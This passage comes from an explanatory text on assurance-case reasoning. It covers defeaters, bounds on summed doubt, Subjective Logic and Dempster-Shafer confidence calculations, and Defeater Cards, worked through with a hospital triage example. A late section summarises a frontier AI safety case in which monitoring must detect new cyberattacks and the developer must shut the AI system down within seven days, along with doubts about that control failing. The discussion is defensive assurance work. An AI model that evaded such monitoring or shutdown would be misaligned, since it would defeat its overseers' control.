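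In the triage case, an interactions module would start with the known pathway from the model to the nurse, the rating on the screen. The trial in which nurses see the rating would provide evidence about this pathway. But if the hospital's laboratory also used the ratings to decide whose blood to test first, nurses would re-examine low-rated patients before their results arrived, and might miss more urgent cases than in a trial where every result was ready.

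A trial in the working emergency department would include the laboratory's effect even if nobody had thought of it, which makes testing the whole system especially valuable for an interactions module. Rushby gives a similar reason for American regulators certifying complete aircraft and engines. The trial would have to be large, because the hospital may miss only one urgent patient in 1,000. It would also need a reliable way to find the patients whom both the model and the nurse had missed.

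## When defeasible support can be combined soundly

A trial in the working emergency department could give the hospital good evidence about its nurses, but the support would be defeasible, meaning that new information could overturn it. The cut rule lets authors join deductive steps freely, but two defeasible steps can each be strong and still provide no support when combined.

In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein write a defeasible step as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …". E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are exceptions, or defeaters. The list ends in dots because, in their view, nobody can ever complete it, just as no hazard analysis is likely to find every hazard.

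*The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) takes two kinds of defeater from the philosopher John Pollock. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from its support, though the claim may still be true. Later writers added undermining defeaters, which cast doubt on the evidence or sub-claims. Suppose the hospital used its first trial to support the claim that nurses who see the rating miss at most 10% of the urgent patients rated low.

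| Kind of defeater | Example |
|---|---|
| Rebutting | An audit of last month's records finds that nurses missed 30% of these patients |
| Undercutting | The nurses in the trial did not see the rating, and nurses who see it may defer to it |
| Undermining | The doctors who decided which trial patients were urgent made mistakes |

The hospital's actual problem is the undercutting one.

### How good support can fail

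New evidence can cancel a defeasible conclusion, as with Tweety the penguin, and further evidence can restore it. In an example that Rushby repeats from epistemology, we see someone who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a library book, and conclude that Tom stole it. Tom's mother then tells us that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library, so we withdraw the conclusion. We then learn that she has dementia and that Tom has no brother, so we return to our first conclusion.

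We should therefore base our beliefs on everything we know, including facts that different teams hold. The people who ran the nurses' trial might find it convincing, while another team has complaints on file about nurses who would not overrule the screen.

Chaining can fail even when nobody learns anything new. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, and 20 of them have an unusual kind of heart attack (A). Of those 20, 19 have normal blood pressure (B). The other 980 patients all have normal blood pressure and can safely wait (C), but none of the 20 with the heart attack can.

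P(B|A) = 19 ÷ 20 = 0.95

P(C|B) = 980 ÷ 999 ≈ 0.98

P(C|A) = 0 ÷ 20 = 0

P(B|A) is the probability of B among the cases that are A. A patient with this heart attack probably has normal blood pressure, and a patient with normal blood pressure can probably wait. Chaining the two steps would send all 20 heart attack patients to the waiting room. The second step is strong only because most patients with normal blood pressure are not having this heart attack.

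"Support" can mean that evidence makes a claim probable, or only that it makes the claim more probable than before. The weaker kind of support can be lost in a deductive step. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give an example in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. Learning that a card is an ace supports the claim that it is the ace of hearts, because the probability rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but the probability that the card is red stays at 1 in 2. High probability does survive such a step, since anyone who is 95% sure that the card is the ace of hearts should be at least 95% sure that it is red. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that evidence for a compound claim has to support every part of it.

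Claims that are each probable can be improbable together. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, but they cannot all lose. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) consider an argument in which every claim above the bottom level rests on four others, with 99% confidence in each bottom claim. If the bottom claims are independent, the probability that they are all true is 0.96 with one level of argument (4 bottom claims) and less than 0.08 with four levels (256 bottom claims).

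A longer argument can still be better than a short one. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of DO-178C, the civil aviation standard for software. For more critical software, it adds a layer of detailed requirements between the high-level requirements and the code. The extra layer requires more evidence, but people can justify two small steps much better than one large one.

### Conditions for joining defeasible steps

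The heart attack example goes wrong because A still matters after we know B. If it did not, P(C|A and B) would equal P(C|B), and the chain would hold:

P(C|A) ≥ P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) = P(B|A) × P(C|B)

The left side may be larger because some cases could be C without being B. With 0.95 and 0.98, the result would be at least 0.93. In the example, P(C|A and B) is 0 because none of the 19 heart attack patients with normal blood pressure can wait.

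A reviewer who joins two such steps should therefore check whether the second still holds for the cases that the first selects. The hospital did this when it tested its nurses on urgent patients whom the model had rated low. Those patients may be harder to recognise than urgent patients in general, so a miss rate for all urgent patients could have been misleading. The hospital did not make the same check for the rating on the screen.

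Shared evidence should count only once. Bloomfield and Rushby (in the 2024 paper) derive how much a new piece of evidence, E₂, adds to our confidence in a claim C when we already have E₁:

P(C|E₁ and E₂) ÷ P(C|E₁) = P(E₂|C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂|E₁)

If E₂ is a second copy of the same trial report, we were certain to see it once we had the first. Both probabilities on the right are 1, so our confidence in C does not change. Suppose we start out 50% confident in C, and the trial's result is nine times as likely if C is true as if it is false. The result should raise our confidence to 90%, however many modules cite it. If two modules cite the trial and we mistake it for two independent trials, we multiply the odds by nine again and reach almost 99%.

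The formula also shows why varied evidence gives more support. E₂ adds most when it would be surprising given E₁ alone but not given both E₁ and C. Further successful tests of the same kind are rarely surprising, so they usually add little. Evidence that partly overlaps is harder to deal with, such as two trials that use the same ward and staff. Goodenough and colleagues report Littlewood and Wright's result that a second line of argument can, in theory, reduce confidence, because it may cast doubt on parts of the first.

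Reviewers also have to search for defeaters again after the modules are combined. The claim that nurses who do not see the rating miss 5% had no unanswered defeater of its own. The undercutting defeater appeared only when the top argument applied that result to nurses who do see the rating. The search also has to continue after deployment. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a way to identify new defeaters after release, as new threats and vulnerabilities come to light, and to deal with the most significant ones first.

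### The sum of doubts

These conditions do not stop many small doubts from adding up, so it is useful to have a limit on the total. Let the doubt about a claim be the probability that it is false. Take a valid argument with premises P₁ to Pₙ and conclusion C. Because the argument is valid, C can be false only if at least one premise is false. It follows that

P(C is false) ≤ P(at least one premise is false) ≤ P(P₁ is false) + … + P(Pₙ is false)

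The second inequality holds because the sum counts every situation with a false premise at least once. If two premises are false together, the sum counts that situation twice, so the limit may be higher than necessary but never too low. The premises need not be independent. Rushby credits the theorem to Ernest Adams's work on probability logic. The limit can't be any lower in general, because in the lottery 100 doubts of 0.01 add up to 1 and the conclusion that every ticket loses is certainly false.

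The limit depends only on the premises at the bottom of the argument. A premise that supports five steps is counted once in the sum, since it has the same truth value in all five.

Multiplying the confidences, which assumes independence, usually gives a higher figure than adding up the doubts and subtracting them from 100%. With six claims at 99%, Bloomfield and Rushby get 94% by either method. With six at 90%, multiplying gives 53% and adding up the doubts gives 40%. A good estimate can be higher than both, although they expect it to lie between the two. In one of their examples, a single operating system kernel keeps programs apart both in time and in memory. If the only likely fault would break both separations, and we are 90% confident in each, then we should be 90% confident in the pair, whereas multiplying would give 81%.

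The limit holds only for deductive steps, but *Assurance 2.0* mistakenly recommends it for other steps too. Suppose the hospital is certain that a nurse re-examines everyone with a low rating, and treats this as a good reason to think that the nurses catch at least 90% of the urgent patients in that group. The premise is certain, so the sum of the doubts is zero, even though plenty of doubt remains about the conclusion.

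In the 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby represent such a gap as a missing premise, M. The weakest M that would fill the gap is "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion". The doubt about M is the probability that the other premises are true and the conclusion is false. Adding this doubt to the sum makes the limit correct again, but the author then needs a number for that doubt.

### Doubts in the triage case

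The hospital's argument is deductive, so the limit applies. Suppose the hospital assigns a doubt of 0.03 to the premise that the model rates at most 1% of urgent patients low when the data are complete, and 0.02 to the premise that the data are complete. Let N be the open premise that nurses who see the rating miss at most 10% of the urgent patients rated low. The hospital has no good basis for putting a figure on its doubt about N, so it assigns none. For simplicity, suppose all the other premises are certain.

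Let T be the top claim. If N is true and T is false, then the model premise or the data premise must be false. Therefore

P(N is true and T is false) ≤ 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05

It is tempting to read this as "if the nurses meet their limit, we can be 95% confident in the top claim". That is a different quantity, the probability that T is false given that N is true:

P(T is false | N is true) = P(N is true and T is false) ÷ P(N is true) ≤ 0.05 ÷ P(N)

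If P(N) is 0.5, the doubt about T given N could be as high as 0.1. If P(N) is 0.1, the doubt could be as high as 0.5, and if P(N) is 0.05 or less, the limit doesn't constrain the doubt.

An example of the worst case has 100 equally likely scenarios. The model premise fails in three of them and the data premise in two others, and the hospital misses its target in all five. Suppose N is true in only ten scenarios, including those five. Once we learn that N is true, the chance that the hospital misses its target is 5 in 10. This could happen in practice if nurses became vigilant mainly when they noticed that the ratings were bad, because their good performance would then be a sign of trouble with the model.

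The hospital could rule this out by adding the premise that learning N was true would not increase its doubts about the model or the data. This premise would need its own support, but with it the doubt about T given N would be at most 0.05, whatever P(N) was.

Without any condition, the doubt about the top claim is at most 0.05 plus the doubt about N. The doubt about N has no figure and could be anything up to 1, so the hospital cannot report an overall confidence. Subjective Logic, a method of calculation that separates ignorance from disbelief, is one way to carry such a missing figure through an argument.

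### The position of Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that evidence rarely proves anything. They confine defeasible support to the bottom of the case, where evidence supports claims, and ask for deductive steps everywhere above. The evidence for a claim must be weighty enough for the claim to serve as a premise in those steps.

A high probability for the claim is not enough, because we may have been confident in it before we saw the evidence. The evidence should also discriminate between the claim and its negation. One of the measures that Rushby recommends, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

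(P(E|C) − P(E|not C)) ÷ (P(E|C) + P(E|not C))

The weight is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. The first trial, which hid the screen, would find a low miss rate even if nurses do defer to the screen. Its result might have a probability of 0.8 whether N is true or false, so its weight as evidence for N is (0.8 − 0.8) ÷ 1.6 = 0. Suppose a second trial, with the rating visible, finds a miss rate of 6%. If that result has a probability of 0.8 when N is true and 0.05 when N is false, its weight is 0.75 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.88. These numbers are invented, and Rushby concedes that credible ones are hard to find. In practice, skilled people usually judge the evidence without them, but it still helps to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

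Rushby distinguishes insufficient evidence from evidence whose whole basis is wrong. If the second trial included too few patients, the hospital could recruit more. Adding patients to the first trial would not help, because it still would not provide evidence about nurses who see the rating.

To expose such mistakes, Assurance 2.0 separates a claim about what someone measured from the more useful claim that the author wants to make. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a Second World War example. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to put armour on its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were no holes, because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back and so were missing from the data.

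The requirement that steps be deductive is called "natural language deductivism". The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the term as a criticism, since everyday arguments seldom work that way, but Rushby adopts it proudly. Both the premises and the conclusion are credible but not certain.

Finally, the justification should be indefeasible, meaning that nobody can imagine new information that would change the decision. Rushby illustrates this with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she would give up that reason if she learned that the clock had stopped. An engineer would object that she never considered whether the clock was working.

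An indefeasible argument can still leave some doubt. A designer may have good reasons to build a system that tolerates two faults, knowing that a third might occur. Assurance 2.0 allows this to remain as a residual doubt if someone has examined the risk, accepted it, and recorded the decision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats a case as incomplete and its top claim as unsupported until each defeater has been refuted or accepted in this way. The hospital can hardly accept the doubt about its nurses yet, because it does not know how often they defer to the screen.

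Rushby calls a case "sound" if its argument is valid, its evidence passes the required thresholds, and its justification is indefeasible. Unlike a sound argument in logic, such a case could still have a false premise that nobody had reason to suspect.

### Inductive steps and the elimination of doubts

Many researchers allow defeasible steps, which they usually call inductive, throughout a case. *CoDefeater* (2024), a study of using language models to help find defeaters, describes this as the typical approach. Rushby reports that Cassano, Chechik and their colleagues go further, holding that assurance arguments cannot be deductive because the systems are too complex and too much about them is uncertain.

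Rushby replies that the purpose of an assurance case is to manage complexity and uncertainty. If a list of hazards may be incomplete, for instance, the author can make its completeness a separate claim, as in Rushby's control system example. This does not reduce the doubt, but it lets reviewers examine it and includes it in the sum of doubts. That is a good reason to prefer Rushby's approach when joining modules.

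A deeper objection comes from the philosophy of science. Scientific laws depend on exceptions that nobody can list in full, so it is unclear how an engineer's argument could do better. For example, a metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in its temperature, unless something rigid encases it, or someone is hammering one end flat, and so on without limit. Rushby admits that nobody can be sure of having found every assumption. But he argues that anyone who uses a deductive step commits to a definite list of assumptions, saying "this is where we make our stand", and has to support the claim that the list is sufficient. An inductive step lets them leave the list open without supporting that claim.

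This answer is persuasive about what authors should write down, but it does not help them find out whether the list is sufficient. Rushby acknowledges that current assurance depends on being able to know and list the possibilities in advance. Designers of conventional aircraft can make this possible with cautious choices. It is much harder with machine-learned software whose workings are opaque, or on a busy road where other drivers behave unexpectedly. Rushby suggests gathering some of the evidence while such systems run. Bloomfield and Rushby add that someone writing a case for an existing AI system may find no reason in its design to believe it has the required properties.

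Critics also worry about the effort of pursuing every conceivable defeater, and about reviewers who raise frivolous ones. Rushby expects a thorough case to contain the answers already, so that its authors can dismiss such objections quickly. This may be true of a nearly finished case, but it doesn't help a team much at the start.

In eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim grows as people identify reasons to doubt it and eliminate them, an idea Goodenough and colleagues take from Francis Bacon. An author attaches rebutting, undercutting and undermining defeaters to the relevant parts of the argument, then argues against each one. Those counterarguments can have defeaters of their own. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes the "Is OK" terminator, a symbol that ends a branch. It marks an inference rule that has no undercutting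 defeaters because its premise is deductively equivalent to its conclusion.

Goodenough and colleagues propose to measure confidence by how many of the identified defeaters the author has eliminated. If the hospital listed ten doubts and dealt with nine, the score would be nine out of ten. The remaining doubt could be the one about nurses who defer to the screen, yet it would count the same as a spelling mistake in the trial report. *Certus* (2025), a language for assessing confidence, instead treats a defeater as a negative premise that lowers confidence in its parent claim by degree.

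The two camps differ less in practice than their slogans suggest. An author who eliminates an undercutting defeater has usually established a side-claim, and a step with no undercutting defeaters left is deductive. Rushby also recommends inductive methods while a case is under development, when its authors do not yet know what they have missed. The camps still disagree about whether authors may leave a gap between the sub-claims and the claim in a finished case without saying what would fill it.

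### Defeater Cards

Both methods need good records of doubts, especially when the people who join the modules did not write them. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers, some from neighbouring fields such as AI model documentation, and drew up 16 criteria for what such records should contain. They used these to design a one-page card for each defeater, organised around the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. A card for the doubt about the nurses might include the following.

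| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Open |
| What | The first trial may not apply to nurses who see the model's rating |
| Why | The argument assumes that seeing the rating changes little; if nurses miss 50%, the hospital exceeds its limit fivefold |
| Who | Raised by a reviewer with experience of emergency nursing |
| When | Whenever a nurse sees a low rating before the examination |
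| Where | The step from the trial to the claim about daily practice |
| How | Run a second trial with the rating visible; until then, the doubt remains |

The questions prompt authors to be specific. Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to little more than "unless it doesn't work".

One of the two systems used to try out the cards is a small drone that has to detect and avoid other aircraft. Its safety argument assumed that several sensors would back one another up, but badly calibrated sensors can err together, and combining their signals then makes the errors worse. The proposed remedy stops the camera from pointing too near the sun. The card also lists radar clutter as a cause, which this remedy would not fix, and failures of several sensors as a remaining risk. A reviewer can see the mismatch because the card puts the causes and the remedy on one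 page.

The other system is a molecular program, a DNA circuit meant to register the order in which its inputs arrive. The original tolerances were based on idealised conditions, and the timing drifted in laboratory experiments. The card's status is "mitigated", but it includes a warning that timing errors may build up when circuits are connected in series. Anyone connecting several of these circuits would therefore have to reassess the timing, even though that doubt was closed for each circuit alone.

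Gohar and colleagues have published twelve more cards, covering seven systems. They have not yet studied how other people use the cards, so there is no evidence that the cards help reviewers find more problems. Like GSN, CAE and SACM, the card format has no field for who must resolve a doubt or what result would be enough to resolve it.

Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors choose or classify defeaters to make a case look robust. For example, the hospital could file twenty careful cards about minor doubts, mark them all as mitigated, and never write one about the nurses.

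## Calculating confidence with open assumptions

The hospital still has no figure for its doubt about N, the open premise that nurses who see the rating miss at most 10% of the urgent patients rated low. Subjective Logic is a form of probabilistic logic that lets an author enter "we don't know" as a value and calculate with it. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses it to assign a value to each claim, assumption and piece of evidence in a GSN argument, and a calculation rule to each link.

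### Opinions

An opinion about a claim consists of four numbers between 0 and 1: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and base rate a. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. The base rate is the probability we would give the claim before seeing any evidence, and authors often set it to 0.5. The expected probability of the claim is

E = b + a × u

so the base rate decides how much of the uncertainty counts in the claim's favour. The opinions below are written (b, d, u), with a base rate of 0.5 unless another is given.

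If nobody has relevant evidence about a claim, the opinion is (0, 0, 1). If the evidence is plentiful but evenly divided, the opinion is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Both have an expected probability of 0.5, so a single probability would hide the difference. An open assumption like N belongs at or near (0, 0, 1), while a refuted assumption is at (0, 1, 0).

Authors can calculate an opinion from r favourable and s unfavourable observations:

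b = r ÷ (r + s + W)

d = s ÷ (r + s + W)

u = W ÷ (r + s + W)

W is usually 2, and a higher W makes uncertainty fall more slowly as evidence comes in. Suppose nurses who could see the model's rating re-examined 18 urgent patients whom the model had rated low, and recognized 17 of them as urgent. The opinion is then (0.85, 0.05, 0.10), with an expected probability of 0.90.

This opinion is about whether the nurses will catch the next such patient, but it is easily mistaken for an opinion about N. On the same data and starting assumptions, the probability that the true miss rate is at most 10% is only about 0.58, because one miss in 18 is also quite likely if the rate is somewhat above 10%.

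### Keeping or absorbing an assumption

Herd and colleagues treat support as conditional deduction. To get from a premise P to a conclusion C, an author needs an opinion about P and two conditional opinions, one about C if P is true and one about C if P is false:

ω(C) = ω(P) ⊚ (ω(C|P), ω(C|not P))

Here ω stands for an opinion and ⊚ for the deduction. The two conditional opinions express the step's side-claim in numbers. The expected probabilities follow the ordinary rule for averaging over two cases:

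E(C) = E(P) × E(C|P) + (1 − E(P)) × E(C|not P)

An author can treat an assumption A attached to a goal G in two ways. The conditional treatment keeps the opinion ω(G|A) and passes it up the argument, so every claim above G also depends on A. The unconditional treatment absorbs A into a single opinion about G:

ω(G) = ω(A) ⊚ (ω(G|A), ω(G|not A))

The author then marks A as consumed, so that nobody discounts for it again higher up.

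The choice greatly affects the hospital's result. Suppose the hospital estimates the probability of its top claim, T, at 0.93 if N is true, and cautiously enters 0 if N is false, although T might still be true then. Its unconditional estimate for T is 0.93 × E(N), and E(N) is the base rate because the hospital has no evidence about N.

| Base rate for N | T, given N | T, with N absorbed |
|---|---|---|
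| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The hospital knows nothing that favours one row over another. The conditional treatment avoids the problem by keeping N explicit, much as the pair (R, T) does for a case without numbers. If a manager insists on one unconditional figure, the hospital should at least show how much that figure changes with the base rate.

### Three scenarios for one argument

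Herd and colleagues apply their rules to a small argument. The top goal, G1, needs both G2 and G3. G2 is the claim that a hazard has been mitigated, and G4 and G5 support it separately. G3 is true if either of two alternative measures, G6 or G7, works. G4, G6 and G7 are supported by evidence, but G5 has none, so its opinion is (0, 0, 1) throughout. Assumption A1 is attached to G1.

For every support link, the opinion about the conclusion is (0.95, 0, 0.05) if the premise is true and (0, 1, 0) if it is false. The three scenarios differ only in the opinions about the evidence.

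| Scenario | Evidence for G4 | Evidence for G6 | Evidence for G7 | Top goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full uncertainty | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Full confidence | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.86, 0, 0.14) |
| Partial confidence | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) |

In the full-confidence scenario, the remaining 0.14 of uncertainty comes entirely from the links, which are the steps from evidence or sub-claims to a claim. Each step is slightly uncertain even when the evidence is perfect.

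The paper gives the same figures for G1 whether or not the calculation takes A1 into account. This is correct only if A1 is certain, so it is safer to read the last column as conditional on A1.

Herd and colleagues also vary the opinion about A1. They label one case "full uncertainty", but its opinion is (0, 1, 0), which is total disbelief. That describes a refuted assumption, whereas the opinion for an open one would be (0, 0, 1). In the partial-confidence scenario, the expected probability of G1 given A1 is 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.845. If G1 is certainly false whenever A1 is false, the expected probability of G1 falls to 0 under total disbelief in A1 and to about 0.42 under total uncertainty.

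### How much an unsupported goal matters

G5 has no evidence, yet the top goal still reaches a belief of 0.74. The reason is the way G5 joins the argument. In the partial-confidence scenario, the opinion about G4 is (0.86, 0, 0.14), and the calculation combines it with G5 by cumulative fusion, the rule for independent sources that bear on the same claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reproduce the rule. For two opinions with subscripts 4 and 5, it is

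b = (b₄ × u₅ + b₅ × u₄) ÷ (u₄ + u₅ − u₄ × u₅)

u = (u₄ × u₅) ÷ (u₄ + u₅ − u₄ × u₅)

With b₅ = 0 and u₅ = 1, the denominator is 0.14 + 1 − 0.14 = 1. Adding a completely uncertain source therefore leaves belief at 0.86 and uncertainty at 0.14.

Now suppose the argument needed G4 and G5 to be true together. For independent opinions joined by AND, both the expected probabilities and the base rates multiply:

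E = 0.93 × 0.5 = 0.465

a = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

There is no disbelief in either goal, so d = 0 and b = 1 − u. Putting this into E = b + a × u gives

0.465 = (1 − u) + 0.25 × u

u = 0.535 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.71

b ≈ 0.29

The missing evidence made no difference under fusion, but here it reduces the belief by two thirds. N enters the triage argument in this second way because the calculation depends on both the nurses' limit and the model's. If an analyst fused the opinion about N with the opinion about the model, the open assumption would have no effect on the result.

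The 0.29 is also odd because we have no belief in G5, yet some in "G4 and G5". That belief comes entirely from G5's base rate. With a base rate of 0.9, belief in the pair would be 0.70, and with 0.1 it would be 0.05, still without any evidence for G5. A reader who takes "belief" to mean support from evidence will be misled.

### Dempster-Shafer methods

Dempster-Shafer theory, an older theory of evidence from which Subjective Logic borrows, needs no base rate. An analyst divides a total weight of 1 among sets of possibilities and may leave some undecided. For example, the hospital might later put 0.6 on "N is true", 0.1 on "N is false" and 0.3 on "either". Its belief in N would be 0.6, and the plausibility of N, which is 1 minus the belief that N is false, would be 0.9. An open assumption with no evidence has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

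Graydon and Holloway describe a method by Cyra and Górski that uses these two numbers. If the side-claim is certain and the conclusion needs all its premises, the method multiplies the premises' beliefs together and their plausibilities together. For G4 and G5, that gives a belief of 0.86 × 0 = 0 and a plausibility of 1 × 1 = 1, so the pair is as open as G5 alone.

A range from 0 to 1 seems to describe the evidence better than a belief of 0.29, although it gives a decision-maker little to work with. The choice of rule matters in other cases too. Dempster's original rule combines independent sources and corrects for conflict between them, but researchers have proposed many replacements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, take this variety as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory. They also think such methods try to judge an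 argument's logic, its strength and the objections to it all at once, and that it is better to judge them separately.

### Shared evidence and invented numbers

The AND rule and cumulative fusion both assume that the opinions rest on separate evidence. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this is often false, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model. If two modules each based an opinion of (0.86, 0, 0.14) on the same trial, cumulative fusion would count the trial twice and raise belief from 0.86 to 0.92. Averaging fusion, which is meant for dependent sources, would leave the opinion unchanged. Herd and colleagues leave a systematic treatment of dependent evidence to future work.

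Someone also has to supply the conditional opinions. The small argument above needs six pairs for its support links and a seventh for A1. Herd and colleagues give every support link the same pair in their worked example, which is fine for an illustration but would be hard to defend in a real case. They suggest counting past instances if data exist and otherwise asking experts to choose from calibrated verbal categories. When there is little information about what happens if a premise is false, they recommend assuming strong disbelief in the conclusion.

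Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques for calculating confidence, most of them based on Dempster-Shafer theory, opinions like those above, or Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by conditional probabilities. They found the same weakness across the field, since no trustworthy source existed for the numbers the techniques required. Few of the proposals included guidance on using the result, so a reader told that confidence was 80% could not know whether that was enough.

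### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway tested the techniques by reproducing the proposers' examples where they could, then altering them to see whether the answers stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques.

In one example from Graydon and Holloway, a system has 21 hazards, and the evidence about one of them is rated 0.05 sufficient, 0.90 insufficient and 0.05 uncertain. A Dempster-Shafer technique still rated the argument for the whole system 0.765 sufficient, compared with 0.801 when the evidence about that hazard was good, because the strong evidence about the other hazards hid the bad result. The rating fell to 0.079 when Graydon and Holloway relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, even though neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

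Cyra and Górski's technique, by contrast, gives confidence levels that are too low. In one case, an analyst was certain that the developers had dealt with four of twenty hazards, had very high confidence about thirteen and high confidence about three. The result was very low confidence in the system's safety. The result was the same for a system where the analyst was certain about nineteen hazards but had almost no support for the claim that the developers had dealt with the twentieth, although most engineers would treat the two systems very differently.

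In a third example, which used a Bayesian network, confidence in the side-claim that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

These examples show that the techniques can fail, but not how often they fail in normal use. Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique with some bad results might still be better than the alternatives, but argue that its proposers have to show this. The evidence they found was a survey of 21 safety experts and one experiment with 31 students, whose answers the researchers used both to tune their technique and to test it.

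The rules that Herd and colleagues use avoid some of these failures. Under AND, total disbelief in one required claim means total disbelief in the whole, however good the other evidence is. But the result is still sensitive to the number of claims. Twenty independent hazards, each with a 0.98 expected probability of being under control, give 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67 before any doubt about the links is included. If an analyst described them as one hazard and still assigned it 0.98, the result would be 0.98.

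Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the counterexamples do not threaten Assurance 2.0, because its users calculate confidence only after judging the argument sound. A claim with terrible evidence would have stopped the review before that point. They regard the relabelling problem as contrived, since evidence split into ten parts should give less confidence in each part. The first reply is convincing, but it means that unfinished claims and defeaters have to be resolved before anyone calculates confidence, so the method would give no figure for a case like the hospital's while the doubt about the nurses remained.

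Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend their earlier methods of multiplying confidences or adding up doubts for general use, because the results are always very low near the top of an argument and hardly reflect its structure. Their new method starts from the reason a step has several sub-claims. For example, two different ways of looking for the same fault can raise confidence, whereas confidence in claims about separate parts of a system is combined as a weighted average.

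### A trial on a cyber-misuse case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the earlier Assurance 2.0 methods to an AI safety case. Using hypothetical details, it expands part of a published template which argues that a model lacks the ability to give cyberattackers dangerous help. The fragment's main claim is that the developer would detect any new type of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. This rests on three sub-claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the developer shuts the system down within one more day. Each sub-claim has evidence and a side-claim, and a fourth side-claim states that the three stages follow one another without delay.

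For illustration, the researchers set the probabilities of the three sub-claims, given their evidence, at 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Multiplying these by the probabilities of the side-claims gave a confidence of 0.2 in the main claim. The doubts summed to more than 1, so the lower limit on confidence was 0. The researchers also calculated that 95% confidence in the main claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. A complete safety case would have many more components.

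To estimate probabilities for such judgements, the researchers also built a panel of 50 simulated experts from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The panel followed the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's forecasts were better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. The researchers then asked the panel how likely eight doubts about the template were to prove correct. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including the concern that developers have commercial reasons not to shut a system down.

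Ten repeated runs gave similar answers, and the study presents this reproducibility as an advantage. But 50 copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Graydon and Holloway had already pointed out that a method that always reports "medium" confidence is also perfectly repeatable. Results on general forecasting questions are also weak evidence about whether executives would switch off a profitable product.

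Other difficulties would remain even with better estimates. The three stages may share a budget and staff, so their failures may not be independent. The sub-claims are also stricter than the main claim requires. If detection took two days and revision three, the first sub-claim would be false, but the developer could still shut the system down on day six. Multiplying the probabilities leaves out such cases. A more thorough case can also score lower, because every extra claim with any doubt reduces the total. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result by hand, but the study found these adjustments subjective.

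Some doubts concerned kinds of attack that no one had thought of yet. Evaluators cannot test a model for these, so the template relied on monitoring. If the monitoring might miss such an attack, someone has to assess the risk without knowing what harm the attack could do. The study suggests relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand attacks that the developer did not foresee.

Practitioners seem unlikely to mind if a case leaves out numerical confidence estimates. The study cites interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

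Even so, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* concludes that producing estimates can improve a case. Writing out the side-claims showed where a delay could break the seven-day limit. Asking whether a successful shutdown drill represented real conditions raised the doubt that staff might ignore the emergency protocol under pressure. The researchers also proposed prioritizing doubts by how much each could affect the argument's logic and the confidence in its top claim, how likely it is to be correct, and how much work it would take to resolve. They did not compare their case with one that others had reviewed without numbers, so a careful review without them might have found the same problems.

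Rough figures may be enough to set priorities. Even without a precise value for N, the hospital can see that the second nurse trial should come before further work on the data feed.

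## Replacing one sub-argument with another

When the developer releases a new version of the triage model, the hospital will want to know whether it can replace the old model module and leave the rest of its case alone. Replacing a module means exchanging one whole sub-argument for another, which requires comparing their interfaces. Engineers might call this substitution, but in CAE that word means a step within a single argument that carries a claim about one object over to another, such as from test tasks to real attacks. That step needs a side-claim that the two objects are alike in the relevant way.

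### From test tasks to real attacks

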